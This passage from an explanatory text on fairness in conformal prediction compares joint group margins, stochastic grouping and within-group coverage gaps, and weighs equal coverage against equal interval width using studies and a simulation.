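Another option is to fit the margins jointly, by quantile regression on the calibration scores with one constant per group. If the constants were 1.0 for everybody, 0.5 for women and 2.0 for people over 65, the 70-year-old woman would get a margin of 1.0 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 3.5. Jung and colleagues used this method in their experiment with 20 overlapping groups. Duchi describes a refinement by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès that, like dual thresholding, includes the new case with a guessed outcome and refits the margins. Each group's coverage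 is then correct to within a small error, but the method has to solve an optimisation problem for every new case.

Zhong and colleagues tried this refinement on the Alzheimer's data. Its coverage differed from their own method's by about one point on average. But for the clinical-risk groups at the 95% level, its intervals were 1.68 times as wide as the pooled reference, compared with 1.42 times for their method. With the other forecasting model, the ratios were 1.87 and 1.44.

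Joint margins still require a list of groups. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) do without one in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* by learning which cases have similar errors and letting them share calibration information. If the model learned the distribution of errors perfectly, every subgroup would have the right coverage. Otherwise, the method guarantees coverage only on average. In their classification tests, it narrowed the coverage gaps between subgroups, but they did not test it on numerical outcomes.

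A group with exactly 90% coverage can include people whose coverage is much lower. In the scattered version of the simulation, calibrating by group gives the majority 90% coverage overall. Within the majority, coverage is 98% for cases with perfectly centred intervals and 64% or less for the 5% of cases with the worst-placed intervals.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured such hidden gaps in classifiers. When they predicted people's occupations from short biographies, calibrating separately for women and men at the 90% level still left coverage gaps between the sexes of up to 16 points within a single occupation. Shifting the scores by occupation before calibrating reduced the largest gap to 9 points and hardly changed the size of the prediction sets. On a survey of how people spend their time, the same adjustment increased the largest gap from 1.0 point to 1.3. They also prove that if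 a group's overall coverage stays fixed, raising coverage for some of its members must lower it for others.

*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) raises a related objection: groups with equal coverage overall can have unequal coverage among people with the same outcome, especially when that outcome is extreme. Better margins can solve only part of this problem, because even oracle intervals cover extreme outcomes less often than ordinary ones.

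### Equal coverage, unequal widths

Equal coverage often means wider intervals for one group. In the medical survey, white people's intervals were 23% wider than non-white people's. In the simulation, the minority's intervals would be more than five times as wide as the majority's. Wider intervals are less useful, which one might see as unfair in itself.

Romano and colleagues would rather show a difference in interval length between groups than hide it, as in their college example. The difference may come from too little data on one group, from features that predict well only for the other, or from a poorly chosen model, and seeing it gives people a reason to look for the cause. Their ideal is intervals with equal coverage and equal length, which they would reach by improving the data and the model.

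*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) argues against equalising coverage across groups. In its experiments, people made decisions with the help of prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should contain the right one. Equalising coverage gave larger sets to the groups that were harder to classify, which put those groups at a disadvantage. How well people did with the sets depended much more on set size than on coverage. The paper therefore recommends equalising the size of the sets, or how often a set contains a single label. The experiments covered only classification, and the paper leaves open whether the same holds for numerical intervals.

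Giving every interval the same width can leave the noisier group with very low coverage. If all intervals in the simulation were equally wide and average coverage were 90%, they would be about 4.1 wide. They would cover practically the whole majority but only half of the minority, the lowest coverage possible for a group of that size when the average is 90%. The majority's intervals would also be nearly three times as wide as necessary.

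How much of the difference in width one could remove depends on its source. After calibration by group, the minority's intervals in the simulation would be about 11 wide, while the oracle's are 10 wide, so better training could narrow them by only about 1. The remaining width comes from noise that none of the 50 features predicts, so an interval narrower than 10 would miss more than 10% of the minority's outcomes.
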